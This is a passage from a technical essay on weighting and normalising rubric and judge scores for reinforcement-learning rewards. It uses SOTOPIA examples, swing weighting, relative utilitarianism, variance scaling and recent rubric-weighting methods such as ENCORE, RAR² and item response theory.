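In the notation used for widths above, a set of changes $\Delta s_j$ in the raw scores leaves the reward where it was if

$$\sum_j \frac{w_j}{W_j}\,\Delta s_j = 0$$

If only two dimensions change, this equation gives the exchange rate stated earlier. When a score moves across its whole range, $\Delta s_j = W_j$ and the reward changes by $w_j$. The weight is therefore the value of going from the worst score to the best, and equal weights make that move worth the same on every dimension.

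On SOTOPIA, a point on any dimension is worth 1/70 of the reward. An agent that leaks every secret drops from 0 to −10 on the secret dimension and loses 10/70. If the same conversation raises its relationship and knowledge scores from 0 to 5 each, it regains the 10/70, and its reward is the same as if it had kept the secrets, learned nothing and left the relationship unchanged. Similarly, a serious crime lowers the reward by as much as fully completing the goal raises it, and getting a free pizza offsets one point lost for impoliteness.

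These trade-offs apply whenever researchers report the plain mean of the seven scores. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) reports this mean but concentrates on believability and goal completion because they give the most insight.

Min-max normalisation with equal weights assumes that going from worst to best is worth the same on every dimension, and that each point on a given scale is worth the same. Nobody designed SOTOPIA's scales to make this true. The knowledge scale runs from learning nothing to learning a lot, while the social-rules scale runs from committing a serious crime to behaving properly, and those two differences are unlikely to matter equally.

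The assumption that every point has equal value is easier to fix. The government manual describes a value function, a curve that converts a measurement into a score. In its office space example, extra room is worth a lot up to about 250 square metres and much less after that, so the curve flattens. A developer can apply this kind of curve to a judge's scores before averaging them. For secrecy, the curve might be gentle at first and then steep, if a vague hint does little harm and disclosing one crucial fact does nearly all of it.

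Adding scores also requires what decision analysts call preference independence, which means that the value of a score on one dimension doesn't depend on the scores on the others. In the manual's example, most people at a restaurant choose a main dish without looking at the wine list, but choose a wine to go with the dish. Conversations easily break this condition. Reaching a goal by fraud is worth less than reaching it honestly, but if a fixed amount is deducted for the fraud, the goal still counts in full towards the sum. According to the manual, simple addition is acceptable for most government work, particularly when the bottom of each scale is the minimum acceptable level. SOTOPIA isn't such a case, because the bottom of its social-rules scale is far below anything a developer would accept.

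### Fixing the ranges before asking for weights

If equal swings are implausible, we can ask someone how much each dimension matters, but people readily give bad answers to that question. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, notes that people easily say health is more important than money without asking how much health or how much money. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney, whom Baron quotes, called the neglect of ranges "the most common critical mistake."

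An experiment on job offers shows how the mistake distorts exchange rates. People gave weights to a difference in starting salary, from $25,000 to $35,000, and a difference in holidays, from either 10 to 20 days or 5 to 25. The second holiday range is twice as wide, so it should get twice the weight relative to salary. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that when people judged importance directly, their weights ignored the range. Someone who gave salary and holidays equal weight in both cases would value a day off at $1,000 with the narrower range and $500 with the wider one. Baron also describes a study of willingness to pay for car safety devices, in which people offered only 20% more for a risk reduction three times as large.

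Swing weighting is the usual way around this problem. The developer first fixes the two ends of every scale, then imagines a response with the worst score on everything and asks which single improvement from worst to best would be most valuable. That swing gets a weight of 100. The developer weights every other swing relative to it, so one that matters half as much gets 50, then divides each weight by the total. The manual's example is a family buying a toaster. The father cares most about even toasting, but his daughter points out that every toaster on their shortlist toasts fairly evenly, so they give evenness 15 points out of 100 and the £12 spread in prices 30.

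For SOTOPIA, a developer might give 100 to the social-rules swing, 80 to secrecy, 60 to goal, 40 to relationship, 30 each to financial benefit and believability, and 20 to knowledge. With these invented weights, a complete leak lowers the total by 80. Gaining five points on relationship and five on knowledge adds 20 + 10 = 30, which no longer offsets the leak. A full swing on goal adds 60, which doesn't offset it either. The developer can review these trade-offs and revise any that seem wrong.

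Swing weighting reduces the error but doesn't remove it. In Fischer's experiments, swing weights responded to the range, but less than they should have, and so did weights from asking about trade-offs directly. Baron reports that responses improved further when people had to name both halves of an even trade themselves. A developer could try this by filling in both blanks in "I would accept a leak as bad as ___ in return for a relationship gain as large as ___".

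Tying weights to ranges would also have prevented the earlier rank reversal, because when a weight rises in proportion to its range, each point on the original scale still adds the same amount to the combined score. According to the manual, the ranking should be the same whether scores are scaled by the range of the options being compared or by a wider, fixed range. This holds only if the weights are adjusted to match the range used.

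Advice on choosing between fixed options needs care when applied to training. The government guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) gives the example of a family choosing a car. Safety is very important, but it should get a low weight if all the cars under review are about equally safe. The cars stay the same while the family decides, whereas a model in training changes in response to the reward. Suppose all current secrecy scores lie between −1 and 0, and the developer therefore cuts the weight on secrecy from 80 to 8. If the formula now divides by a width of 1, each point lost still lowers the reward by 8, provided worse leaks aren't clipped to −1. If it still divides by the declared width of 10, each point lost lowers the reward by only 0.8, so the penalty for leaking has fallen tenfold because the model wasn't leaking.

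### Relative utilitarianism

The best theoretical case for the recipe comes from welfare economics, where the same formula is a rule for choosing on behalf of a group of people. It starts from the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that consistent choices among lotteries can be represented by a utility function on an interval scale. If a person would just as soon have outcome $x$ as a 70% chance of their best outcome and a 30% chance of their worst, $x$ has a utility of 0.7 on a scale where worst is 0 and best is 1. Relative utilitarianism puts everyone on this scale and adds:

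$$U(x) = \sum_i \frac{u_i(x) - \min u_i}{\max u_i - \min u_i}$$

Relative utilitarianism applies min-max normalisation with equal weights to people's utilities instead of to scores on different dimensions. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that it is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of the axioms behind Arrow's impossibility theorem.

Dhillon and Mertens mainly weaken the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In Arrow's version of this condition, society's choice between two options may depend only on how each person ranks those two. This rules out information about how strongly people feel, because that information comes from comparing the two options with others. For example, Ann's preference for tea over coffee looks mild if she would risk losing both for a small chance of champagne. Dhillon and Mertens drop the requirement that society ignore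 such differences in strength of preference.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation from four axioms, each of which narrows down the weights.

- **Pareto.** If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, and someone finds it better, society prefers it. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, a society that also chooses consistently among lotteries must then rank them by a weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights.
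- **Separability.** The rate at which society trades Ann's utility against Bob's depends only on what Ann and Bob want. Each person's weight can then depend on that person's own preferences but not on anyone else's.
- **Invariance.** The rates stay the same when people change their minds only about redundant options, meaning ones that everybody regards as equivalent to some lottery over the rest. This makes each weight a constant, so society can't discount people for having bad taste.
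- **Anonymity.** Society treats everyone alike, which makes the constants equal.

The proof also needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. Börgers and Choo describe Dhillon and Mertens's own system as relying on a very weak monotonicity axiom and continuity. Without continuity, the system's other axioms would let a person's weight depend on how many others share the same preferences.

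Invariance is much weaker than Arrow's condition, so it still allows rankings to reverse when an option is added. An option that is worse for someone than all the others isn't redundant, since no lottery over the others is as bad. Adding it can therefore change that person's scale, and with it society's choice between two other options. Those who accept relative utilitarianism accept this drawback in order to use information about strength of preference. Börgers and Choo point out that restoring Arrow's condition would also restore the impossibility.

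Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule more directly. They keep Harsanyi's framework and add that society should be indifferent between two options when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and nobody else has a preference. They measure strength on the 0-to-1 scale and acknowledge that using this measure to compare people is a normative judgment. Comparing people this way treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, even if their capacities differ.

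### Whether the argument carries over to dimensions

The Pareto axiom transfers easily. Judge errors aside, a developer wants a response to win if it is better on at least one dimension and worse on none.

Treating evaluation scores as utilities is more of a problem. A person's utilities are derived from their choices among lotteries, which is what makes the steps on the scale equal. A secrecy score is just the mark a judge gave, so its steps may not be equal. A developer could check this by asking whether a guaranteed score of −5 is as good as a coin toss between 0 and −10, and adjust the scale if it isn't. The end points also differ. In relative utilitarianism, 0 and 1 are the worst and best outcomes available to a person, while the declared range of a score may include a serious crime that is unlikely to come up in a conversation about an antique chair.

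Separability fails when dimensions overlap. If a rubric scores politeness and courtesy separately, a sensible developer gives each less weight relative to accuracy than politeness would get alone, so the weights depend on what else is in the rubric. Börgers and Choo avoid the extreme case by excluding profiles in which two people have identical preferences.

Anonymity is the hardest axiom to justify for dimensions. Applied to people, it expresses the moral conviction that nobody counts for more because of who they are. Dimensions have no moral claim to equal treatment, so a developer may weight learning new facts below obeying the law. Zhou and colleagues regard secrecy and social rules as a baseline, which already sets these two dimensions apart from the other five. The axiom has some force when the dimensions stand for different people's interests, such as the user's goal and a third party's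 privacy. Even then, it supports giving equal weight to each person rather than each dimension, since one person may have three dimensions and another only one.

A society also has no one who can stand outside the group and report the true exchange rate between Ann's welfare and Bob's, so economists look for a fair rule instead. In a training reward, the exchange rate between secrecy and relationship depends on what the developer wants, and the developer can answer questions about it. Börgers and Choo present their result as a description of the trade-offs that a planner's choices reveal, without arguing that a planner should make them. On this reading, the theorem identifies the attitudes that equal weights on 0-to-1 scales would express, but gives a developer little reason to adopt them.

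### Range or variance

Some developers will still want a neutral starting point, because they have dozens of criteria or no opinion about the trade-offs. Sen doubted that scaling from 0 to 1 provides one. He argued that setting each person's worst outcome to 0 and the sum of their utilities across all outcomes to 1 is just as symmetrical and can give different results.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, reply that some neutral rules are better than others. They mainly consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to give each theory influence in proportion to its probability. They suggest, more speculatively, that the same methods could help combine goods that have no common measure, such as human welfare and the environment. Their test is "equal say", which requires that theories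 with equal probability have equal influence on decisions. Sen's alternative fails this test because it treats a theory with a few terrible outcomes differently from its mirror image, with a few wonderful ones.

They also reject scaling by the range. In their example, Sophie is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory on which every act is either permitted or forbidden, and lying is forbidden. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. With both theories scaled from 0 to 1, lying lowers the strict theory's score from 1 to 0, while a few deaths barely change the utilitarian score because its range covers billions of lives. Under this scaling, Sophie should therefore tell the truth, even if she gave the strict theory a probability of one in a hundred million.

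They propose to equalise the variance instead, so that a theory's typical differences count and not only its extremes. A reward that mixes a pass/fail check with a graded score has the same structure. Suppose five of ten responses pass a format check, and the goal scores are one 0, eight 5s and one 10. If both are scaled by range, passing the check is worth 10 goal points, although eight of the ten responses have the same goal score. The standard deviations are 0.5 for the check and about 2.2 for goal, so equalising them makes a pass worth about 4.5 goal points.

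The formal argument measures a theory's influence by its distance from a theory that is indifferent between all options. Equal influence means equal variance if distance is the ordinary straight-line kind, and equal range if distance is the largest single deviation. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice, so this argument alone doesn't rule out the range. Their second argument, which favours variance, considers how much a small increase in a theory's probability would improve decisions by that theory's own standards. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about the same project, describes the work less confidently, as having failed "in a certain sense". It also notes that no rule of this kind can satisfy both the Pareto condition and independence of irrelevant alternatives unless it lets one party dictate. Switching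 from range to variance therefore doesn't prevent rank reversal.

Scaling by variance has a drawback that matters more for rewards than for moral theories, because a model's behaviour determines the spread of its scores. Suppose goal scores have a standard deviation of 2, and every conversation either keeps all its secrets or leaks them all. If 1% of conversations leak, the standard deviation for secrecy is about 1, and with equal weights a complete leak lowers the reward as much as losing 20 goal points. If half of them leak, the standard deviation is 5, and a leak lowers the reward only as much as losing 4 goal points. Each leak therefore counts less as leaks become more common. With declared ranges, a leak is equivalent to losing 10 goal points in both cases.

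Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord offer a solution to this, although they developed it for a different reason. They distinguish narrow methods, which normalise afresh for each decision, from broad ones, which normalise once over all the decisions a person might face. They show that every narrow method can lead to cycles, recommending A over B, B over C and C over A, and they prefer broad methods. The equivalent in training is to freeze each dimension's standard deviation, like a frozen dataset range. A leak then lowers the reward by the same amount throughout training, but that amount still depends on how many leaks the dataset contains. A developer who has a view about how much a leak should lower the reward can set the width or the weight directly.

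## Choosing the weights, and what equal weights do

How often a dimension determines which response wins depends on its weight in the formula, how much its scores vary, and whether they move with the other scores. The weight sets only how much each rescaled point adds to the reward, so a weight of 1/7 does not give a dimension one seventh of the influence on training.

### Nominal and effective weights

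Write $z_j$ for the rescaled score on dimension $j$, so that $r = \sum_j w_j z_j$. The effective weight of the dimension is its share of the variance of $r$:

$$e_j = \frac{w_j\,\text{Cov}(z_j, r)}{\text{Var}(r)}$$

The covariance is positive when responses that score well on dimension $j$ also tend to have high rewards. Like nominal weights, effective weights add up to 1.

Suppose a reward is the plain average of two uncorrelated scores, goal and believability. After rescaling, goal has a standard deviation of 0.30 and believability only 0.05. Because the scores are uncorrelated, the numerator reduces to $w_j^2$ times the variance of $z_j$.

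| Dimension | Nominal weight | Standard deviation | Contribution to variance | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believability | 50% | 0.05 | 0.25 × 0.0025 = 0.000625 | 2.7% |
| Goal | 50% | 0.30 | 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225 | 97.3% |

The standard deviations differ by a factor of 6 and the effective weights by a factor of 36. If both scores are roughly normally distributed, the response with the better goal score gets the higher reward in about 95% of pairs, and the response with the better believability score gets it in about 55%.

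Under equal weights, a lead of 0.1 on believability still makes up for a deficit of 0.1 on goal, but two responses rarely differ by 0.1 on believability. Nominal weights of 6/7 for believability and 1/7 for goal would equalise the effective weights. They would also make a full-range difference in believability count six times as much as a full-range difference in goal, which few developers would accept. So when an effective weight is low, a developer should first find out why the scores bunch together.

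GRPO compares responses only with others to the same prompt, so only the variance within each group matters. A score can vary widely between easy and hard prompts and still have an effective weight near zero in every group. This is common with pass/fail criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) found that between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria received the same verdict for every response in a group. Such criteria don't affect which response scores highest in that group, whatever their nominal weights.

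An effective weight can be negative. Suppose conciseness has a standard deviation of 0.1, completeness has a standard deviation of 0.3, and their correlation is −0.5. With equal nominal weights, the effective weights are −7% for conciseness and 107% for completeness. More concise responses therefore tend to get lower rewards, even though the formula adds points for conciseness.

### Double counting and outvoting

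Positive correlation also matters. Suppose a rubric has separate criteria for accuracy, politeness and courtesy, each with a weight of 1/3 and the same standard deviation. If the politeness and courtesy scores always agree and neither is correlated with accuracy, they act as a single manners criterion with a weight of 2/3. Variance depends on the square of the weight, so the effective weights are 20% for accuracy and 80% for manners. Merging politeness and courtesy into one criterion, with the same weight as accuracy, would make the effective weights 50% each.

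*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this with a question about longer hours. One response explains both benefits and drawbacks, but a less informative one scores higher because three overlapping criteria all give credit for its recommendation.

In their other example, two minor criteria outweigh an essential one. One response to a question about the capital of France correctly says Paris. Another names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing, so it scores higher under equal weights. If correctness, heading and closing were the only criteria, the right answer would score 1/3 and the wrong one 2/3.

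Weights can stop minor criteria from together outweighing an essential one, but only if the weights are very unequal. With pass/fail criteria, the essential criterion needs more than half the total weight. In a rubric of ten criteria where the nine minor ones are weighted equally, that means more than nine times the weight of each minor criterion.

Double counting is easier to fix. A developer can compute the correlations between criteria and merge the overlapping ones or share one weight between them. Yang and colleagues tested an existing method that reduces the weights of correlated criteria and found that it raised agreement with preference labels by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points on six benchmarks, compared with equal weights. Correlation alone doesn't prove overlap, though. Accuracy and completeness may rise together because capable models manage both, and a developer may want to keep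 full weight on each.

### When a judge separates some criteria more sharply than others

Scores on a criterion can vary because some responses meet it and others don't, or because the judge is inconsistent. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, separate these two sources of variation. Their judge is a language model that answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a response meets a criterion. The score $D_k$ on criterion $k$ is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The score is positive when "yes" is more probable, and it has no fixed limits.

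Let $Y_k$ be 1 if the response truly meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward gain is the difference between the average scores in the two cases:

$$\Delta_k = (\text{average score when the criterion is met}) - (\text{average score when it is missed})$$

Each score is then a baseline, plus $\Delta_k$ if the response meets criterion $k$, plus a residual $\varepsilon_k$ that averages zero. With equal weights over $K$ criteria, meeting criterion $k$ adds $\Delta_k / K$ to the expected reward. With the small model Mistral-7B as judge, the gains $\Delta_k$ on one dataset averaged about 22 points, with a standard deviation of about 9, so equally weighted criteria changed the reward by very different amounts.

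For two responses $i$ and $j$ that meet $S_i$ and $S_j$ criteria, the difference in reward splits into three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk})}_{\text{gain imbalance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residuals}}$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain. If it is positive, the base signal favours the response that meets more criteria. The imbalance term helps that response if it meets the high-gain criteria and hurts it if the other response meets them.

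The imbalance can reverse a ranking, as an invented example shows. The judge scores the first of three criteria with high confidence, giving 18 when a response meets it and −18 otherwise. It scores each of the other two 6 or −6. The gains are therefore 36, 12 and 12, which average 20. Response A meets the second and third criteria, and response B meets only the first. A's scores are −18, 6 and 6, so its mean is −2. B's are 18, −6 and −6, so its mean is 2. The base signal favours A by 6.67, but the imbalance term is −10.67, so B's mean is 4 higher.

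The same pattern appeared more weakly with real scores. Fan and colleagues used Mistral-7B on the PointRubric dataset and found that the reward ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response and 86.44% when it didn't.

Equalising the gains, the obvious remedy, made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tested it. They used the true labels to rescale each criterion's scores to average 0 for responses that missed it and 1 for responses that met it. They judged the rankings by the share of groups in which the reward ordered every pair of responses correctly, leaving out pairs in which both responses met the same number of criteria.

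| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Gains equalised | Scores clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30% | 70.26% | 77.22% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87% | 12.39% | 16.11% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89% | 79.14% | 85.37% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99% | 21.95% | 42.12% |

They explain that dividing a score by its gain also divides the residual. In the invented case, a random error of 6 points becomes 0.17 on the first criterion but 0.5 on the second and third, so half a criterion's worth of reward now depends on chance. The original imbalance was partly useful because it gave little influence to the criteria that the judge could barely tell apart.

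Some of the fall may come from the equalising procedure itself. If every response in a group met a criterion, or every response missed it, Fan and colleagues could not compute a gain and left that criterion's scores unchanged. Random variation of several points in those scores could then easily outweigh the criteria with a gain of 1. When they started from probabilities between 0 and 1, which avoids most of this mismatch, equalising still lowered the share of correct groups in all four settings, but by 0.9 to 5.5 points instead of 2.5 to 15.

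The last column of the table shows their own remedy, clipping. For each prompt, the program sorts all the scores in the group, across responses and criteria, and splits them into a low and a high cluster. It picks the split that leaves scores closest to their cluster's median, then clips every score to the interval between the two medians. In the invented case the medians are −6 and 6. A's scores become −6, 6 and 6, and B's become 6, −6 and −6, so A wins by 4. After clipping, no criterion can change the difference between two rewards by more than the width of the interval divided by $K$.

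Fan and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing tasks, using three random seeds for each reward. On the benchmark WritingBench, the model scored 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores and 52.2 after training on clipped ones. Clipping needs no labels, so it is easy to add for judges with unbounded scores. But the interval comes from the group, so an extra response can still change the order of two others, as with any group range.

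The last comparison tested weights on PointRubric, which officially gives hard criteria a weight of 3 and soft ones a weight of 1. The correct ranking for this test was the one given by the official weighted total. Even so, using the official weights in the reward lowered the share of correct groups in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two. The formula multiplies each criterion's weight by its gain, so a criterion with three times the weight but a third of the gain counts the same as the others.

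### The case for equal weights

Psychologists in the 1970s studied a similar problem, predicting an outcome such as a student's grades from several pieces of information. The standard method, regression, finds the weights that best fit past cases. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that equal weights often do about as well. In one of his examples, people's predictions of graduate students' grades at the University of Illinois correlated with the real grades at 0.33. Regression weights reached 0.57 on new cases, and equal weights reached 0.60. Regression had fitted some of the chance patterns in its sample, which equal weights avoid because they aren't estimated from data.

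Howard Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, argued mathematically that replacing the best weights with equal ones usually reduces accuracy only slightly, because the weighted sums are more alike than the weights are. The seven invented swing weights from earlier ran from 100 for social rules down to 20 for knowledge. If the seven scores have equal variances and are uncorrelated, the sum using those weights has a correlation of 0.88 with the plain sum. If every pair of scores instead correlates at 0.5, the correlation between the two sums rises to 0.98.

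This argument depends on conditions that a training reward may not meet. Dawes and Wainer standardised their predictors to have equal variances, which min-max normalisation doesn't guarantee. Their predictors were also mostly positively correlated with each other. If two scores correlate at −0.5, their 3:1 weighted sum and their equally weighted sum correlate at only 0.76. More seriously, training on a reward changes the model's responses, so two rewards that agree on nearly all of today's responses can still disagree on the responses that training on one of them produces.

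Equal weights also average out the judge's random errors. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula. If the errors on each criterion are independent, with variance $\tau^2$, and the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1, the error in the reward has variance

$$\tau^2 \sum_j \alpha_j^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j \alpha_j^2}$$

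The effective number of criteria, $M_{\text{eff}}$, is largest when the weights are equal, and it then equals the actual number. The seven swing weights reduce it slightly, from 7 to 5.4. It falls much further when an essential criterion is given enough weight that the others cannot outweigh it. In a rubric of ten, giving that criterion half the weight and splitting the rest equally among the other nine reduces the effective number from 10 to 3.6.

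Bhattarai and colleagues point out that averaging does not remove systematic and correlated errors. A judge that favours a response overall may score it too high on every dimension. If the errors on seven equally weighted dimensions have pairwise correlations of 0.5, averaging them reduces the noise only as much as averaging 1.75 independent scores would.

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) tested the choice of weights directly in training, in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two models, first on example diagrams and then by reinforcement learning, to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. A program scores each diagram from 0 to 1 on whether it follows the rules of the notation, is simple enough to read and is faithful to a reference diagram. An invalid diagram gets −1. They compared equal weights with three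 versions that put 60% of the weight on one dimension and 20% on each of the others. The table gives the average scores for rules, readability and faithfulness, in that order, with the number of valid diagrams out of 105.

| Weighting | Llama 3.1 8B | Valid | Qwen 2.5 14B | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.926, 0.934, 0.594 | 102 | 0.888, 0.923, 0.567 | 101 |
| 60% rules | 0.662, 0.884, 0.551 | 82 | 0.881, 0.930, 0.585 | 99 |
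| 60% readability | 0.871, 0.813, 0.593 | 82 | 0.812, 0.946, 0.592 | 102 |
| 60% faithfulness | 0.801, 0.822, 0.564 | 38 | 0.816, 0.962, 0.548 | 92 |

Giving a dimension more weight always lowered Llama's score on that dimension. With 60% of the weight on rules, the model converged on a narrow set of similar diagrams that mostly broke the rules. Changing the weights partly steered Qwen. Extra weight on readability improved readability and faithfulness by about 0.02 each on matched descriptions, but lowered the rules score by 0.08. Extra weight on faithfulness made the diagrams more readable but slightly less faithful.

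Rombach and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that all three scores describe the same diagram, so optimising hard for one can damage the structure that the others depend on. The second is that they think a 60% weight makes the comparison between the four attempts at each prompt depend on one score. That score may hardly differ between the attempts, leaving mostly noise. The second reason is less convincing, because a score that hardly varies has a low effective weight even at 60%, and the other two scores would still decide most comparisons.

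The advice to use equal weights by default is stronger than the results support. When Llama started without the training on example diagrams, equal weights produced the collapse, with a rules score of 0.664. The version with 60% of the weight on faithfulness did better on all three dimensions and scored 0.867 for rules. When two separate programs computed the same equal-weight reward, Llama's rules score was 0.926 with one and 0.869 with the other, so chance or software details can evidently produce gaps of that size. The experiment does show that raising a dimension's weight doesn't reliably raise its score.

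### Asking people or models for weights

A developer who has a view about the criteria's relative importance can express it as weights, preferably by swing weighting. When rubrics differ from prompt to prompt, there may be thousands of sets of criteria, too many to weight by hand, so developers usually ask a language model for the weights. Yang and colleagues found that this helped only slightly and did worse than equal weights on two of their six benchmarks.

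Their alternative is to ask the model, for every pair of criteria, which one matters more. The program asks each question twice, reversing the order of the criteria the second time, and treats the two as equal if the answers disagree. If criterion 1 beats criterion 2, the program records that criterion 1's weight should be $\alpha$ times criterion 2's, for a fixed $\alpha > 1$. It then computes weights whose ratios are as close as possible to the recorded ones (the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios). With $\alpha = 3$, a criterion that beats two equal rivals gets a weight of 3/5, and each rival gets 1/5. If the answers contradict each other too much, as when 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, the program repeats the comparisons and shows the model its earlier reasons.

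The better weights also helped in training. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on each reward and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to a reference model's, corrected for length. The rate was 16.7% before training, 19.1% with equal weights and 23.5% with weights from pairwise comparisons. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 42.1%, 43.7% and 46.4%. Yang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which probably inflates the accuracy figures slightly, although any $\alpha$ of 2 or more gave similar results.

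### Fitting weights to preferences

If people have compared pairs of responses, the weights can be fitted to their choices. The simplest method uses the same formula as a reward model, in which the probability that people prefer A to B is $\sigma\big(\sum_j w_j (z_{Aj} - z_{Bj})\big)$, and finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. A more elaborate method trains a network to pick different weights for each prompt. Fan and colleagues used a network with only 609 parameters, which takes as input the judge's scores and whether each criterion is hard or soft.

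A criterion gets a low fitted weight if people don't care about it, if the judge scores it inaccurately or if another criterion already covers it. This helps prediction but makes the weights hard to interpret as measures of importance. The weights also depend on which responses were sampled. If no response in the sample leaks a secret, people's choices contain no information about how bad a leak is, and the fitted weight on secrecy could be almost anything.

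### Reducing the influence of noisy criteria

Three recent methods are designed to detect unreliable criteria without needing human choices. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules. Rules with more evenly spread ratings were worse at picking the response people preferred. The paper measures this spread by entropy, which is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was between −0.84 and −0.96, depending on the dataset. *ENCORE* therefore sets each weight in proportion to $e^{-H_k/2}$, where $H_k$ is the entropy of rule $k$. The adjustment is gentle, since on a five-point scale one weight can be at most about 2.2 times another.

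On a safety benchmark, this raised accuracy from 85.5% to 88.5%. Most of the gain came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different underlying model, overall accuracy rose from 77.7% to 83.1%, but equal weights were a weak baseline there, since random weights averaged 80.6%.

The method gives the highest weight to a rule on which every response gets the same rating, because those ratings have zero entropy, even though the rule can't distinguish between responses. Low entropy can mean that the judge is decisive or that the rule is irrelevant to the data, and a developer should check which before trusting the weights.

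Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, measure reliability more directly by repeating the judgment. For each criterion, a judge gives a pass or fail five times to each of 16 responses. If half the responses pass every time and half fail every time, the criterion separates them clearly. If every response passes two or three times out of five, the apparent differences are noise. The program estimates how much of the variation in the average verdicts comes from real differences between responses:

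$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance between responses}}{\text{variance between responses} + \text{judge noise}/5}$$

It drops a criterion from that group's reward unless it is sufficiently confident that $\rho$ is at least one half. Developers can exempt criteria they want to keep for ethical reasons. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, more than 40% of criteria gave unstable verdicts during training. The comparison method also averaged five judgments, so the improvement comes from dropping criteria rather than from the extra judging.

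The third method, from Yazdani and colleagues, applies item response theory to criteria. In exam design, this theory gives each question a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. Here, a response of quality $z$ passes criterion $j$ with probability $\Phi(a_j(z - b_j))$, where $a_j$ is the discrimination, $b_j$ is the difficulty and $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A small network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the text of the criterion, and the reward is the value of $z$ that best explains which criteria the response passes and fails. If $\Phi$ were replaced with the logistic curve, which is slightly different, the reward would rank responses exactly as a weighted sum with the discriminations as weights.

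The program also uses the same numbers to choose which criteria to judge. A model trained with only half the criteria judged scored within 0.1 points of one trained on the full rubric with ordinary points. But the method assumes that the scores on every criterion depend on one underlying quality. That is plausible for a science question with twelve required facts, but not for a negotiation in which pursuing the goal makes it harder to keep a secret.

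### What the gains are worth

The measures in the table differ, so its rows are not directly comparable.

| Method | Baseline | Gain in percentage points | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons (Yang and colleagues) | Equal weights | 1.3 to 4.2 in agreement with preference labels | 90 queries per prompt for ten criteria |
| Small fitted network (Fan and colleagues) | Equal weights | −0.2 to 5.2 in groups ranked entirely correctly | Labelled rankings |
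| Entropy weights (Li and colleagues, *ENCORE*) | Equal weights | 3.0 and 5.4 in accuracy on safety tasks | Almost none once ratings exist |
| Dropping unstable criteria (Yin and colleagues) | Preset weights | 3.1 and 3.7 in average test score | Five judgments per criterion |
| Item response theory (Yazdani and colleagues) | Preset points | 1.7, 0.1 and −0.2 in criteria met | A network to predict difficulty and discrimination |

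These gains are modest, roughly as Dawes and Wainer would have predicted. A better judge can matter more. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, replacing Mistral-7B with Qwen3.6-27B raised the share of correctly ranked groups from 75.30% to 84.89% on one dataset and from 14.87% to 36.99% on the other, with equal weights throughout. A developer with a weak judge and a limited budget should probably spend it on a better judge first.

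After that, the choice depends on the rubric. Pairwise comparisons suit rubrics that mix essential requirements with matters of style. The program computes the weights once per prompt and reuses them for every response, but the number of queries grows with the square of the number of criteria, so a rubric of 30 needs 870. Entropy weights take so little computation that they are worth trying whenever ratings already exist, with a check for rules whose ratings never vary. Repeated judging makes sense when a test shows that verdicts often change. It added less than 3% to training time because the calls ran in parallel, but the developer still pays for five judgments instead of one. The benefit of item response theory is mainly that it needs fewer judge calls, since two of the three models trained with it did no better than with ordinary points.

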